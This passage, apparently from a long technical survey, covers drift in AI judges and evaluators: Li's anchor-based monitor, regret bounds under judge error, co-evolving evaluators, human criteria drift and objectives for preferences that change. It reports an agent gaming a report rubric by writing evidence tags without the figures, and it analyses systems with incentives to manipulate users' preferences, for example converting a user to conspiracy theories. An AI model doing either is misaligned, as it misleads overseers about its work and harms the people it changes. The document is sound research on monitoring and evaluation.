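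Each rater received the essays in random order, so the later essays were no worse on average. An AI system's later answers, however, may come from a changed system. If one judge scores everything once, the scores alone cannot separate a change in the system's quality from a change in the judge's severity. Uto's model would tend to attribute a change in scores to the judge, because it assumes that all items come from the same distribution of quality. The developer still needs old items to rescore, or a second judge whose standard has stayed the same.

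If the judge has only become stricter or more lenient, the change is fairly simple to correct using fixed items. In Sunkavalli's essay study, changing the judge produced a false 133-point decline. Calibrating the judges on essays with human scores reduced this to 0.1 points, although the judges still disagreed about individual essays.

### A live monitor with frozen anchors

These methods compare periods after the fact. A developer who runs a system every day also wants a warning soon after something changes. That requires repeated checks, and each one can raise a false alarm. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the developer runs it every week on independent data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%.

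In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) proposes a monitor that stays valid under constant checking and is meant to show whether the system or the judge has changed. One of its two parts, the main monitor, tracks the system's ordinary answers. A cheap AI judge scores all of them, and a stronger, more expensive one scores a random 30%. The main monitor raises an alarm on strong evidence that quality has fallen more than 0.05 below its starting level for any combination of rubric and topic.

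The anchor monitor is used to detect changes in the strong judge. Before monitoring starts, the developer sets aside a fixed set of anchors, here 200 items with human labels. After every five ordinary answers, the current strong judge scores one randomly chosen anchor. The system's new answers can't affect the anchors, so a lasting change in their scores has to come from the judge.

For each anchor score, the monitor calculates a gap between the judge's score y and the human label h, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

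g = (y − h + 1)/2

A gap of 0.5 means perfect agreement, and a stricter judge produces lower values. The baseline q is the original judge's average gap over all the anchors. The monitor detects departures from q, so the original judge doesn't have to agree with people.

### Betting on a change

The monitor measures evidence as the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the judge has changed. For a bet that the judge has become stricter, each anchor score multiplies the wealth by:

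1 + λ(q − g)

The stake λ has to be set before the score arrives, and it can be at most 1/(1 − q) so that the wealth never becomes negative. A separate bet that the judge has become more lenient uses g − q, with a maximum stake of 1/q.

Suppose the baseline is 0.55, so the original judge scored 0.10 above the human labels on average. Li's method raises the stake when earlier gaps have consistently pointed one way, but a fixed stake of 1.5 keeps the arithmetic simple. Five anchor scores from a judge that has become stricter might look like this:

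| Anchor | Human label | Judge's score | Gap g | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 1.08 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.45 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 1.26 | 2.20 |

The third score was more generous than the original judge's usual score, so the wealth fell. Over all five scores, the judge was 0.25 stricter on average, and the wealth more than doubled. At that pace, the wealth would reach 100 after about 30 anchor scores. In Li's experiments with an artificial shift of 0.25, the median alarm on one dataset came 120 answers after the change, or about 24 anchor scores.

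If the judge has not changed, the average gap is still q, so the multiplier averages 1 and the bet is fair. The wealth starts at 1 and has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 100 would have more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This result, Ville's inequality, covers the whole run, so the developer can check after every score without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

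Li tracks two directions for each rubric, so five rubrics give ten wealths. An alarm threshold of 100 then keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 10%. With four rubrics, the threshold for the same limit is 80. In general, the threshold is 2R/α, where R is the number of rubrics and α is the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm.

The proof assumes the developer knows the baseline exactly. That is true in Li's experiments, which reuse stored scores, but a live judge often gives slightly different scores when it repeats a task. A baseline from one pass would then contain a small error, which could make the wealth grow over a very long run. Averaging several passes would reduce the error.

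### The guard window

A stricter judge lowers the scores of ordinary answers too, so it can also set off the main monitor. Li's rule therefore compares the times of the two alarms, using a guard window of W answers:

- If neither monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is "none".
- If the anchor alarm comes before the main alarm, or no more than W answers after it, the verdict is "judge". An anchor alarm alone gives the same verdict.
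- If the main alarm comes and no anchor alarm follows within W answers, the verdict is "system".

In one run with a stricter judge, for example, the anchor alarm came at answer 735, before the main alarm at answer 1,098, so the verdict was that the judge had changed.

Li proves that if only the system changes, the chance of wrongly blaming the judge is at most α, however long the window is. The only drawback of a longer window is therefore that the developer has to wait longer before blaming the system.

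The opposite mistake, blaming the system for a change in the judge, has no equivalent limit. It happens whenever the main alarm comes more than W answers before the anchor alarm. Li proves that a longer window or more frequent anchor scores never make this mistake more likely, and that sampling more answers for the main monitor never makes it less likely, but doesn't prove how likely it is. Li nevertheless claims in the paper's conclusion that changes in the judge are guaranteed to be blamed on the system at a rate of at most α. Neither the proofs nor the experiments with few anchors support that claim.

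### Two changes of judge

Li tested the monitor on two collections with human ratings, HelpSteer2 (AI assistants' answers) and TL;DR (summaries). Each run had 1,200 answers and started with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Li tested two changes to the judge, each made at answer 300.

Li replaced the original judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash without notifying the monitor, which raised scores by up to about 0.07. Li calls this a silent version change, though the new judge is also a smaller model. In the other change, Li kept the original model but gave it a stricter prompt that told it to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. This lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR.

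| | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| New version: verdict "judge" | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Stricter prompt: verdict "judge", W = 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt: verdict "judge", W = 150 | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt: verdict "judge", W = 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| No change: false verdict "judge" | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| Only the system got worse: verdict "system" | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |

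The version change tests detection but not attribution. The main monitor reacts only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge could hardly have set it off, and the change was unlikely to be attributed to the system. Detection was also slow, with a median delay of about 500 answers on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR. The 60 out of 60 figure slightly overstates the detection rate. In Li's comparison with other detectors, the method's rate on HelpSteer2 is 97%, apparently because two of the alarms came before the change.

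The stricter prompt is a better test of attribution because it lowers ordinary scores too. The correct verdicts came sooner on TL;DR, where the judge changed more. But half of the 120 runs on each dataset also included a real decline in the system, and Li counts "judge" as correct for those as well, reasoning that once the judge has changed, its scores are no longer reliable evidence about the system. That is sensible, but a verdict of "judge" then doesn't rule out a decline in the system. To check for one, the developer would have to rescore some old answers with the new judge, as in the March and September example.

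A verdict of "none" can also be wrong. When only the system got worse, the monitor missed it in 17 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 2 of 60 on TL;DR.

Li also tried a rolling z-test, which compares recent anchor scores with the baseline at the 5% level every time a new score arrives. Li describes this as the industry's default practice. It raised false alarms in 75% of unchanged runs on HelpSteer2 and 67% on TL;DR. An older method, Page–Hinkley, was calibrated on 60 unchanged runs. It reduced false alarms to 8% on HelpSteer2 and 3% on TL;DR, but it detected the new version in only 8% and 40% of runs, respectively.

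All the runs are simulations that draw on stored scores. The 60 runs with the new version are random samples from a single change of judge, so they provide little evidence of how the method would handle other judges. Li is the paper's only author, and independent tests with other companies' models would make the results more convincing.

### Too few anchors

The monitor performed much worse when Li used 50 anchors instead of 200 and scored an anchor after every 20 answers instead of every five. With an artificial shift of 0.25 in the judge's scores and a window of 50 answers, it wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR.

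This happened because the anchor alarm came too late. On HelpSteer2, the median anchor alarm came after 420 answers, compared with 120 in the larger setup. Those delays correspond to 21 and 24 anchor scores, so the alarm took about the same amount of evidence in both setups, but the evidence arrived a quarter as fast on HelpSteer2. Meanwhile, the main monitor was still using the changed judge on 30% of ordinary answers. Its alarm came roughly 300 answers before the anchor alarm, and the guard window closed in between.

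Checking more of the system's answers makes this worse, unless the developer also scores anchors more often. With a stricter prompt, an anchor score every five answers and a window of 50, raising the main monitor's sampling rate from 10% to 30% increased the share of HelpSteer2 runs that blamed the system from 7% to 33%. Li recommends choosing the main monitor first, then scoring anchors often enough to keep up with it, and using a longer window to catch most of the remaining errors.

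Subtle changes take more evidence to detect. The smaller setup detected the new version in only 7% of runs on either dataset. A setup with 150 anchors, one after every eight answers, detected it in 62% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 38% on TL;DR.

Sunkavalli detected most version changes with only 20 essays, perhaps partly because the check compared the old and new scores for the same essay. Li compares each new score with a human label and an overall baseline, which leaves more random variation between items. Sunkavalli's changes were also different in size, and a one-time check needs less evidence than one that must stay valid indefinitely.

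### What the monitor costs

Li reports costs as a fraction of what it would cost to have the strong judge score every ordinary answer. The cheap judge adds 0.125, the strong judge's 30% sample adds 0.30 and the anchors add 0.20. The total was about 0.64 with a window of 50 answers, and 0.68 to 0.71 on HelpSteer2 with a window of 300. A much sparser version cost 0.21 but missed most declines in the system.

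At Li's prices, the strong judge costs about $1.87 to score 1,200 answers, and the anchors account for about $0.37. These figures leave out the human labels, which would probably cost more if a developer had to collect them. The anchors would be worth having even if the strong judge scored every ordinary answer, because those extra scores could not show whether the judge had changed.

### Human labels and changes the average hides

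Li assumes that the human labels remain a valid reference, and recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time. However, a mistaken or outdated label cannot cause an alarm by itself, because the same labels appear in the baseline and in the later gaps and cancel out on average. This leaves half the difference between the current judge's average score on the anchors and the original judge's. Such a label does affect what an alarm means, since a judge that correctly follows a revised standard sets it off just as a faulty one does.

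The monitor also tracks only averages. If a new judge is stricter on weak answers and more lenient on strong ones by the same amount, the average gap may not change even though the scores now mean something different. An average can also hide a reversed order or a loss of resolution, both of which Zhang and Yang distinguish from a shift in the mean. A change that affects only one topic, such as code, is hard to detect because Li pools the anchors from all topics.

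A developer could track weak and strong anchors separately. With five rubrics, this would double the number of wealths to 20 and raise the threshold to 200. Because wealth grows by multiplication, reaching 200 takes only about 15% more anchor scores than reaching 100 at the same rate of growth. The bigger drawback is that each group would receive only half of the anchor scores.

Old anchors also can't show how the judge handles new kinds of answer. If an unchanged judge agrees less with people because the cases change, as in the experiments by Kleinkop and colleagues, it will still give the old anchors the same scores and trigger no alarm. To detect this, a developer also has to collect human labels for some recent answers and compare them with the judge's scores.

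## If the learner follows the judge closely, can both go wrong together?

Both can go wrong together. Regret is calculated from the losses the judge reports, so a learner that closely follows a drifting judge drifts too. The damage depends on the gap between the reported losses and the intended ones, and no tracking bound includes that gap.

### From judged regret to intended regret

Let ℓ_t(x) be the judge's loss for choice x in round t, and let h_t(x) be the loss under the intended standard. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε_t in that round, whatever the choice. Then, for any benchmark u_1, …, u_T:

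1. The learner's intended loss is at most its judged loss plus the error: h_t(x_t) ≤ ℓ_t(x_t) + ε_t.
2. The benchmark's intended loss is at least its judged loss minus the error: h_t(u_t) ≥ ℓ_t(u_t) − ε_t.
3. Subtracting the second line from the first and adding up the rounds gives:

Σ h_t(x_t) − Σ h_t(u_t) ≤ Σ ℓ_t(x_t) − Σ ℓ_t(u_t) + 2 Σ ε_t

Regret against the intended standard is at most regret against the judge plus twice the judge's total error. The error counts twice because the judge may overrate the learner's choice and underrate the benchmark's in the same round. The proof doesn't need convex losses, and it works for a fixed or moving benchmark and over any single stretch of rounds.

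In the version of the running example where the intended standard favours brief answers throughout, the error is 0 until the judge switches and 1 for the remaining 4,000 rounds, so the last term is 8,000. Measured against always answering briefly, a learner that switches when the judge does has a judged regret of −4,000. The inequality therefore limits its intended regret to 4,000, exactly the number of times it was wrong.

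As with comparisons, a uniform shift in severity does no harm, so a developer can remove it before working out ε_t.

A judge with a small average error can still leave the learner with large intended regret. Suppose 999 styles of answer each have an intended loss of 0.2, and the judge scores them all to within 0.01 of that, but it gives one further style a loss of 0.1 when it deserves 0.6. The average error is about 0.01. If every style's error were that small, the extra regret over 10,000 rounds would be at most about 200. But training steers the learner towards whatever the judge overrates, and if the learner settles on that one style, its intended regret over those rounds is about 4,000.

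### A chain of small recalibrations

Suppose answers differ only in length, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the loss is the distance from the preferred length. The intended length stays at 0.2, which is also the length the judge prefers at the start. Before each block of 100 rounds, the developer recalibrates the judge against its predecessor, and each new version prefers answers that are 0.005 longer.

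After 100 recalibrations, the path length is 0.5. The tracking bound √(T(1 + P_T)) is about 122 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.012 a round before constants, so by this measure a learner can follow the judge very well. But the judge now prefers a length of 0.7, which is 0.5 away from its original preference. A learner that copied the judge perfectly would have no judged loss but an intended loss of about 2,500, roughly 20 times the tracking bound. A learner that stopped updating after the first recalibration would have an intended loss of 50.

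Checking each version against the last is unlikely to reveal the problem. Suppose the two versions' scores for the same item differ by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The developer would need about 6,400 items for a shift of 0.005 to equal two standard errors. The shift from the original to the twentieth version is 0.1, which would need only 16 items to meet the same threshold.

The direction of the errors matters more than their size. If each recalibration is equally likely to move the judge up or down, the errors partly cancel, and the judge's typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of the number of recalibrations. If the developer recalibrates against a fixed reference instead of the previous judge, the errors don't accumulate.

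| Each recalibration is off by 0.005 | Distance after 4 | After 25 | After 100 | Total intended loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the previous judge, always the same way | 0.02 | 0.125 | 0.5 | about 2,500 |
| From the previous judge, in a random direction | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | about 270 |
| From a fixed reference | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 50 |

The last column is for a learner that copies the judge exactly. If the errors around the fixed reference also have random signs, the path length is about 0.5 in all three rows, so the tracking bound is the same even though the intended losses differ by a factor of 50.

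Real recalibrations probably mix both types of error. With a random error of 0.005 and a consistent bias of 0.001 per recalibration, the accumulated random error is larger at first, but the accumulated bias equals it after 25 recalibrations and is larger after that. A few harmless recalibrations therefore give a developer little evidence about whether the hundredth will be harmless.

If a fixed reference, such as an anchor set with human labels, contains a mistake, the mistake passes to every later judge, though it doesn't grow. A fixed reference also keeps the judge at the old standard when the developer has good reason to revise that standard.

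### When the answers change the judge

The answers a judge sees may also change its standards. Raters who read polished answers all day may come to expect polish, and a company may train its next AI judge on the current system's outputs.

Ordinary regret ignores this influence. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, write the loss as f_t(x_1, …, x_t), so that it can depend on every choice the learner has made so far. With a fixed benchmark y, the two measures are:

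Ordinary regret = Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_t) − min_y Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_{t−1}, y)

Policy regret = Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_t) − min_y Σ f_t(y, …, y)

Ordinary regret scores the benchmark's answers using a judge that has reacted to the learner's past answers rather than the benchmark's own. Arora and colleagues point out that no learner could ever be in that position. Policy regret instead uses the score the benchmark would have received if it had given all the answers and the judge had reacted to those. If the learner's past answers don't affect the judge, the two measures are the same.

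For example, suppose every answer has a loss of 0.2, minus 0.1 if it is thorough, plus 0.4 if the previous answer was thorough, because the judge now expects more. Over 10,000 rounds, the approximate totals are:

| Learner | Loss | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always thorough | 5,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Always brief | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

A thorough answer does better by 0.1 in any single round, so a learner with low ordinary regret will end up giving thorough answers. But it would have lost far less if it had never raised the judge's expectations. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret, and in this example it does not.

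Low policy regret isn't necessarily what the developer wants either. If thorough answers really are better by 0.1 and the judge scores more harshly only because its expectations have risen, the always-brief learner is worse by 1,000 under the intended standard. It gets good scores by keeping the judge's expectations low. Policy regret accounts for a learner's influence on the judge, but any influence that lowers losses counts as an improvement. This is one reason to ask whether training gives systems an incentive to change people's preferences.

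The inequality between judged and intended regret still holds for policy regret, but it is harder to use. The error ε_t must also cover the judge that the benchmark's answers would have produced, and nobody observes that judge.

### What no learner can guarantee

Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can keep its policy regret below a fixed share of the number of rounds against every judge that reacts to its past choices. For example, a judge can pick the style the learner is most likely to choose first, then give a loss of 1 in every later round if the learner opened with that style and 0 otherwise. With two styles, the learner opens with the one the judge picked at least half the time, so its expected policy regret over 10,000 rounds is about 5,000 or more. Its ordinary regret is zero, because its choices after the first round don't affect its loss.

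The proof relies on a judge that never forgets a first impression. If the judge's reaction depends only on the current answer and the m before it, a simple change to the learner is enough. It keeps each choice for a batch of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and then updates once on the average loss. Most of the batch then shows how the judge responds to that choice when it has become the norm. If the original algorithm's regret over J rounds is R(J), the policy regret is at most:

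τ·R(T/τ) + T·m/τ + τ

Longer batches reduce the second term, which covers the rounds when the judge is still reacting to the previous choice, but they give the learner fewer updates. For a learner that chooses from a list and sees only the loss of its own choice, the best batch length gives a rate of T^(2/3). In the example with two styles, m is 1 and batches of ten rounds give a bound of about 2,000.

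Arora and colleagues also extend the method to benchmarks that switch a limited number of times, so it can handle a judge that changes on its own and also reacts to the learner. Even with one switch, the leading term in the same example is about 4,800.

Raters with long memories are a bigger problem. If their expectations depend on the last 1,000 answers, the basic bound with two styles and no switches is below the maximum possible loss only in runs longer than about 75,000 rounds, even with the best batch size. Slow changes in raters' expectations are therefore the hardest for the guarantee to cover.

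### Evaluators that change with the system

Several groups deliberately let the judge change along with the system it grades. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) does so because a system's answers to a question become similar in quality as it improves, and an unchanged judge may stop telling them apart. In DynamicRubric, one model therefore writes a new rubric for each set of answers, and another checks every answer against it.

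The rubric writer is rewarded partly for criteria that separate the answers. If a share p of the answers meets a criterion, the reward for that criterion is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half of them meet it and 0 when all do. But reversing every verdict leaves this reward unchanged, so it can be just as high for a rubric that favours bad answers as for one that favours good ones. Only a second reward, for ranking a set of anchor answers correctly, pushes the writer towards rubrics that favour good answers.

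Removing the anchor reward lowered the rubric writer's average accuracy on six tests from 58.1% to 56.9%, and removing the separation reward lowered it to 52.7%. The small effect of the anchors is weak evidence that they are unnecessary, because all versions started from the same model and the comparison didn't run through repeated rounds. In a second round of training, an updated rubric writer improved the system more than the old one did on all four writing benchmarks. The developers use the method for WeChat's search service, where they refresh the anchors as objectives change. If the new rankings came from the previous judge instead of an independent source, refreshing the anchors would recreate the chain of recalibrations.

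*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for better AI agents by repeatedly editing their code. The system can change its judge only at set checkpoints, so the same frozen judge grades every agent in between. At a checkpoint, a new judge can replace the old one only if it scores higher on a fixed set of items with objective or human labels. After a replacement, the system discards the old judge's grades.

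Their guarantee has the same factor of two as the inequality above. If every estimated score on the anchor set is within η of the true one, the winning evaluator is at most 2η worse than the best candidate. With η = 0.0025, 100 successive replacements could lower the true score by a total of 0.5 if each new evaluator only had to match its predecessor. But if the developer keeps the original evaluator among the candidates every time, no later winner can be more than 0.005 worse than the original.

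That protection applies only to performance on the anchors. On DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, Iacob and colleagues developed an AI code reviewer alongside the programming agent. The reviewer's estimated score rose from 0.03 to 0.22 over the first three replacements, yet each of these reviewers still approved nearly every patch, whether or not it passed the tests. Compared with its predecessors on the same patches, the final reviewer approved fewer failing ones (19%, down from 85%) but also fewer working ones (47%, down from 89%). The agent still solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, against 75.0% for a search without a changing reviewer. It could also learn from the benchmark's own tests, which limited the harm a lenient reviewer could do.

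Iacob and colleagues also add outputs that the previous evaluator accepted to a pool, and reward the next evaluator for rejecting outputs in that pool. For scientific papers, this produced a reviewer that accepted AI-written and human-written work at similar rates. But the pool changes the target each time the evaluator is replaced, which adds a term to the possible loss. Some of the papers in the pool may also have deserved acceptance. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor set lets evaluators drift.

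### Ten anchors and an outside judge

A learner's progress is weak evidence that its judge is still valid. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a metric from small automatic checks and let it evolve together with an agent's written skills. They used ten items with reference answers to guide the metric, and measured the results on a separate test set that neither process could read. Training with this metric gave the agent 88–110% of the improvement it made with the true metric or, for report writing, with the best available rubric.

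Without the safeguards that tied it to the ten items, the metric collapsed in all three report-writing runs and passed 94–100% of the attempts it graded. The agents still improved about as much, apparently because practice helped even without meaningful grades. A developer who looked only at the agents' results would not have noticed that the metric had stopped working.

The agent also gamed the rubric when writing reports. The rubric rewarded tags that point to evidence, and the agent sometimes wrote a tag instead of the figure. At the worst points, about 30% of the tags had no number beside them. The rubric score rose by 0.26, but an outside AI judge preferred the original reports in 88% of the pairs with a clear winner. Adding one check cut the share of tags without a number to about 1%.

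The outside judge was also wrong, because it penalised the tags even where the task required them. Zhang and colleagues explained the format to the judge and had it assess the stored reports from before and after the repair. The agent's reports won 51.5% of comparisons before the repair and 77% after. Rewriting a judge's instructions after an unwelcome verdict could easily bias it towards the system, but using the same new instructions for both sets of reports makes this comparison more credible. The tests are small, though, with three runs per task and at most 48 held-out items.

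### Other ties to the task

Developers can also freeze the judge while the learner trains. *JET* (2026) describes a judge that evolves on labelled examples and then stays fixed while the learner adapts. This breaks the feedback loop, but the judge may become less useful as the learner's behaviour changes.

Other methods rely on consistency. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two of them. One requires the scores for individual steps to add up to the outcome of the whole task, and the other updates the reward only when several critics agree. The first checks the judge's scores against something independent of the judge, provided the outcome is measured correctly. The second protects less, because critics with the same bias will agree on the same mistake.

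*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses no labels or benchmark scores during adaptation. Its evaluator checks the files and application records an agent produces against the task's fixed requirements. A reviewer compares each proposed evaluator's report with the current one's on the same outputs, and adopts the new evaluator only if it wins regardless of which report is shown first. On AutomationBench, a set of office workflows, the method completed 37.0% of tasks, compared with 35.4% when the evaluator couldn't change and 42.6% for another search method that could see the benchmark's scores.

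The reviewer compares each evaluator with its predecessor, so the recalibrations form a chain, although the task requirements are a fixed reference. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the agent, evaluator and reviewer may misread evidence in the same way. In one finance task, the evaluator mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and the system chose a failing output. The experiments allow at most two evaluator replacements per task and start afresh with each task, so they don't show what would happen after a hundred replacements.

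## Is a moved standard a considered revision or accumulated error?

Before updating a fixed reference such as an anchor set, a developer needs to know why the judge's standard moved. The developer often can't tell from the judge's scores, because a considered revision and an accumulated error can produce the same scores.

### Criteria that change during grading

Careful graders often revise their criteria, sometimes within an hour. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied how nine practitioners who used language models in their work used EvalGen, a tool that suggests grading criteria, asks the user to mark some outputs as good or bad, and picks the automatic checks that best match those marks. Their task was to evaluate how well a model had extracted named entities, such as people and companies, from 100 tweets.

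Shankar and colleagues found that participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but that grading helped them work out their criteria. They call this criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had started by rejecting any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities were proper nouns. Another participant began to reconsider the rule about hashtags after noticing that some outputs included "#Nike" and others "Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

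Some participants went back and changed earlier grades, but one twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with previous grades. Consistent labels can therefore hide a change in the rater's opinion, and a developer who rewards raters for consistency may encourage this.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle if people had more time. Participants adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw, so new outputs could always prompt new changes, much as new cases do in court. The study couldn't test this because the sessions lasted 45 to 75 minutes, which left little time for repeated revision.

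The study is good evidence that thoughtful people change their criteria, but it doesn't show that the changes were improvements. The move from "all" to "most" may have corrected a needlessly strict rule, or it may have lowered the standard to a level the model could meet.

### Improvement or overfitting

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared the criteria people wrote before and after seeing AI outputs. The participants were ten experts (five dietitians and five mathematics teachers) and ten lay people who had used a dietitian or tutor. Each wrote criteria for three tasks from the prompt alone, then read three AI answers to each prompt and revised or added criteria. Five language models did the same.

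Some additions look like real improvements. One dietitian added a rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended these potentially harmful diets. Other changes seem to reflect what the dietitians noticed in the answers. Before reading them, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 each. Criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. The dietitians' attention had moved, though they may have kept their earlier criteria, since the second count covers only new and revised ones.

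The experts, lay users and models also set more similar criteria after reading the answers, often because those criteria described features the answers already had. Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is genuine criteria drift and how much is overfitting to a few examples. They point out that people who receive the same information tend to shift their beliefs in the same direction. If that is happening here, agreement among raters who have read the same answers is weak evidence that their new standard is better.

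Language models tended to derive their later criteria from the answers and, unlike the people, didn't add criteria about missing or incorrect content. An AI judge that rewrites its rubric after reading a system's outputs could therefore approve the system's mistakes.

Everyone in Szymanski and colleagues' study saw the outputs, so there was no comparison group that had time to reconsider their criteria without seeing them. The researchers also didn't test whether the revised criteria led to more reliable scores.

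Shankar and colleagues recommend tools that let people refine their criteria as they grade, whereas Szymanski and colleagues would collect experts' criteria before showing them any outputs, then bring the experts back to look for errors and omissions. The second approach takes more of the experts' time, but it records the standard before the system can affect it.

### The same labels from fatigue and revision

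Suppose a rater marks eight outputs for a task like the one in the EvalGen study:

| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities that aren't proper nouns | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Label | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Good | Bad |

The rater rejects outputs 2 and 4 for a single slip but accepts outputs 5 and 7 with the same fault. Two explanations predict exactly these labels. The rater may have decided that one slip doesn't matter, or may be tired and overlooking single slips while still noticing three.

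Bayes' rule shows what this means for the developer:

Odds of revision after seeing the labels = odds before × P(labels | revision) / P(labels | fatigue)

The labels are equally likely whether the standard was revised or errors accumulated, so they don't change the odds. A developer who thought there was a 70% chance of a revision before looking at the labels should still think so afterwards. Going from eight labels to 8,000 doesn't help if the two explanations keep predicting the same labels.

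The scoring experiments suggest that fatigue usually adds some random errors, which could help distinguish it from a revised standard. But if fatigue causes a rater to make the same error consistently, the labels will look just like those of a rater who has changed the rule.

### Whose preferences should count?

A developer who knew exactly how a standard had changed might still not know which version to follow. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a model called a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP).

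An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. A DR-MDP adds the person's cognitive state, θ, meaning anything that affects their judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition rule gives the probability of both the next state of the world and the next θ, so a system's actions can change the person as well as the world.

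In the paper's main example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially values each exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further exposure at +100.

One option is to score each step by Bob's preferences at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. Over ten steps of exposure, the first scores −100 and the other nine add 900, for a total of 800. If doing nothing is worth 0, the best policy is to convert Bob, although his original self would value the same ten steps at −1,000. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks implicitly optimize this objective, because each click reflects the user's state at the time.

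They prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states and a permanent switch between them. If the average reward after the switch can exceed the best average without it, a system that maximises real-time reward has an incentive to cause the switch in any long enough run. Any reward lost at first matters less as the run gets longer. Planning over a shorter period removes only some of these incentives. Clickbait, for example, brings reward immediately and loses the user's trust only later.

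A system that scores every step by Bob's initial preferences would gain nothing by changing the scorer. But if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him that way, and if he later recovers by chance, it will convert him again. Retraining on Bob's latest preferences might not help, because if he is still a conspiracy theorist, he would ask for more of the same.

Judging a system by a person's initial preferences can even reward it for changing the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition would encourage him to write poetry and make him miserable.

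A drifting judge poses the same two risks. A system trained on the judge's latest scores can earn higher scores by changing what the judge likes. Holding it to fixed anchor scores instead may preserve a standard that its holders have outgrown.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose whose preferences count:

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Main weakness |
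|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores objections from every earlier stage |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock those preferences in |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Doesn't let the system help people improve on that path, and can still reward influence |
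| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Can still reward influence such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set that the developer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

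They consider standard RLHF similar to final reward because raters compare answers after reading them. An answer can then win by flattering the rater or hiding information.

ParetoUD is their own proposal. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", which means that a policy π must be at least as good as inaction according to every θ:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for all θ

Here EU_θ is the expected total reward under θ, and π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the developer picks one that can't be improved for any θ without making it worse for another. This protects each version of the person, but in Bob's case every exposure is worse than doing nothing for his original self, so only inaction passes.

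Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are simple, and they assume the system knows every reward function and how the person's preferences change. That assumption strengthens the result, because the difficulty remains even with full information.

They also show that the same numbers can describe influence that seems good. For instance, a student might dread the first mathematics lesson as much as Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, then come to love the subject. Most people would approve of the teacher but not of the system that converted Bob. The rewards and transitions don't include the information that distinguishes the two cases.

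### How the change came about

The missing information may be the process that led to the change. In *The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of essays, Ammann argues that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, makes the same case. Legitimacy here depends on how someone's values changed, not on whether the new values are good.

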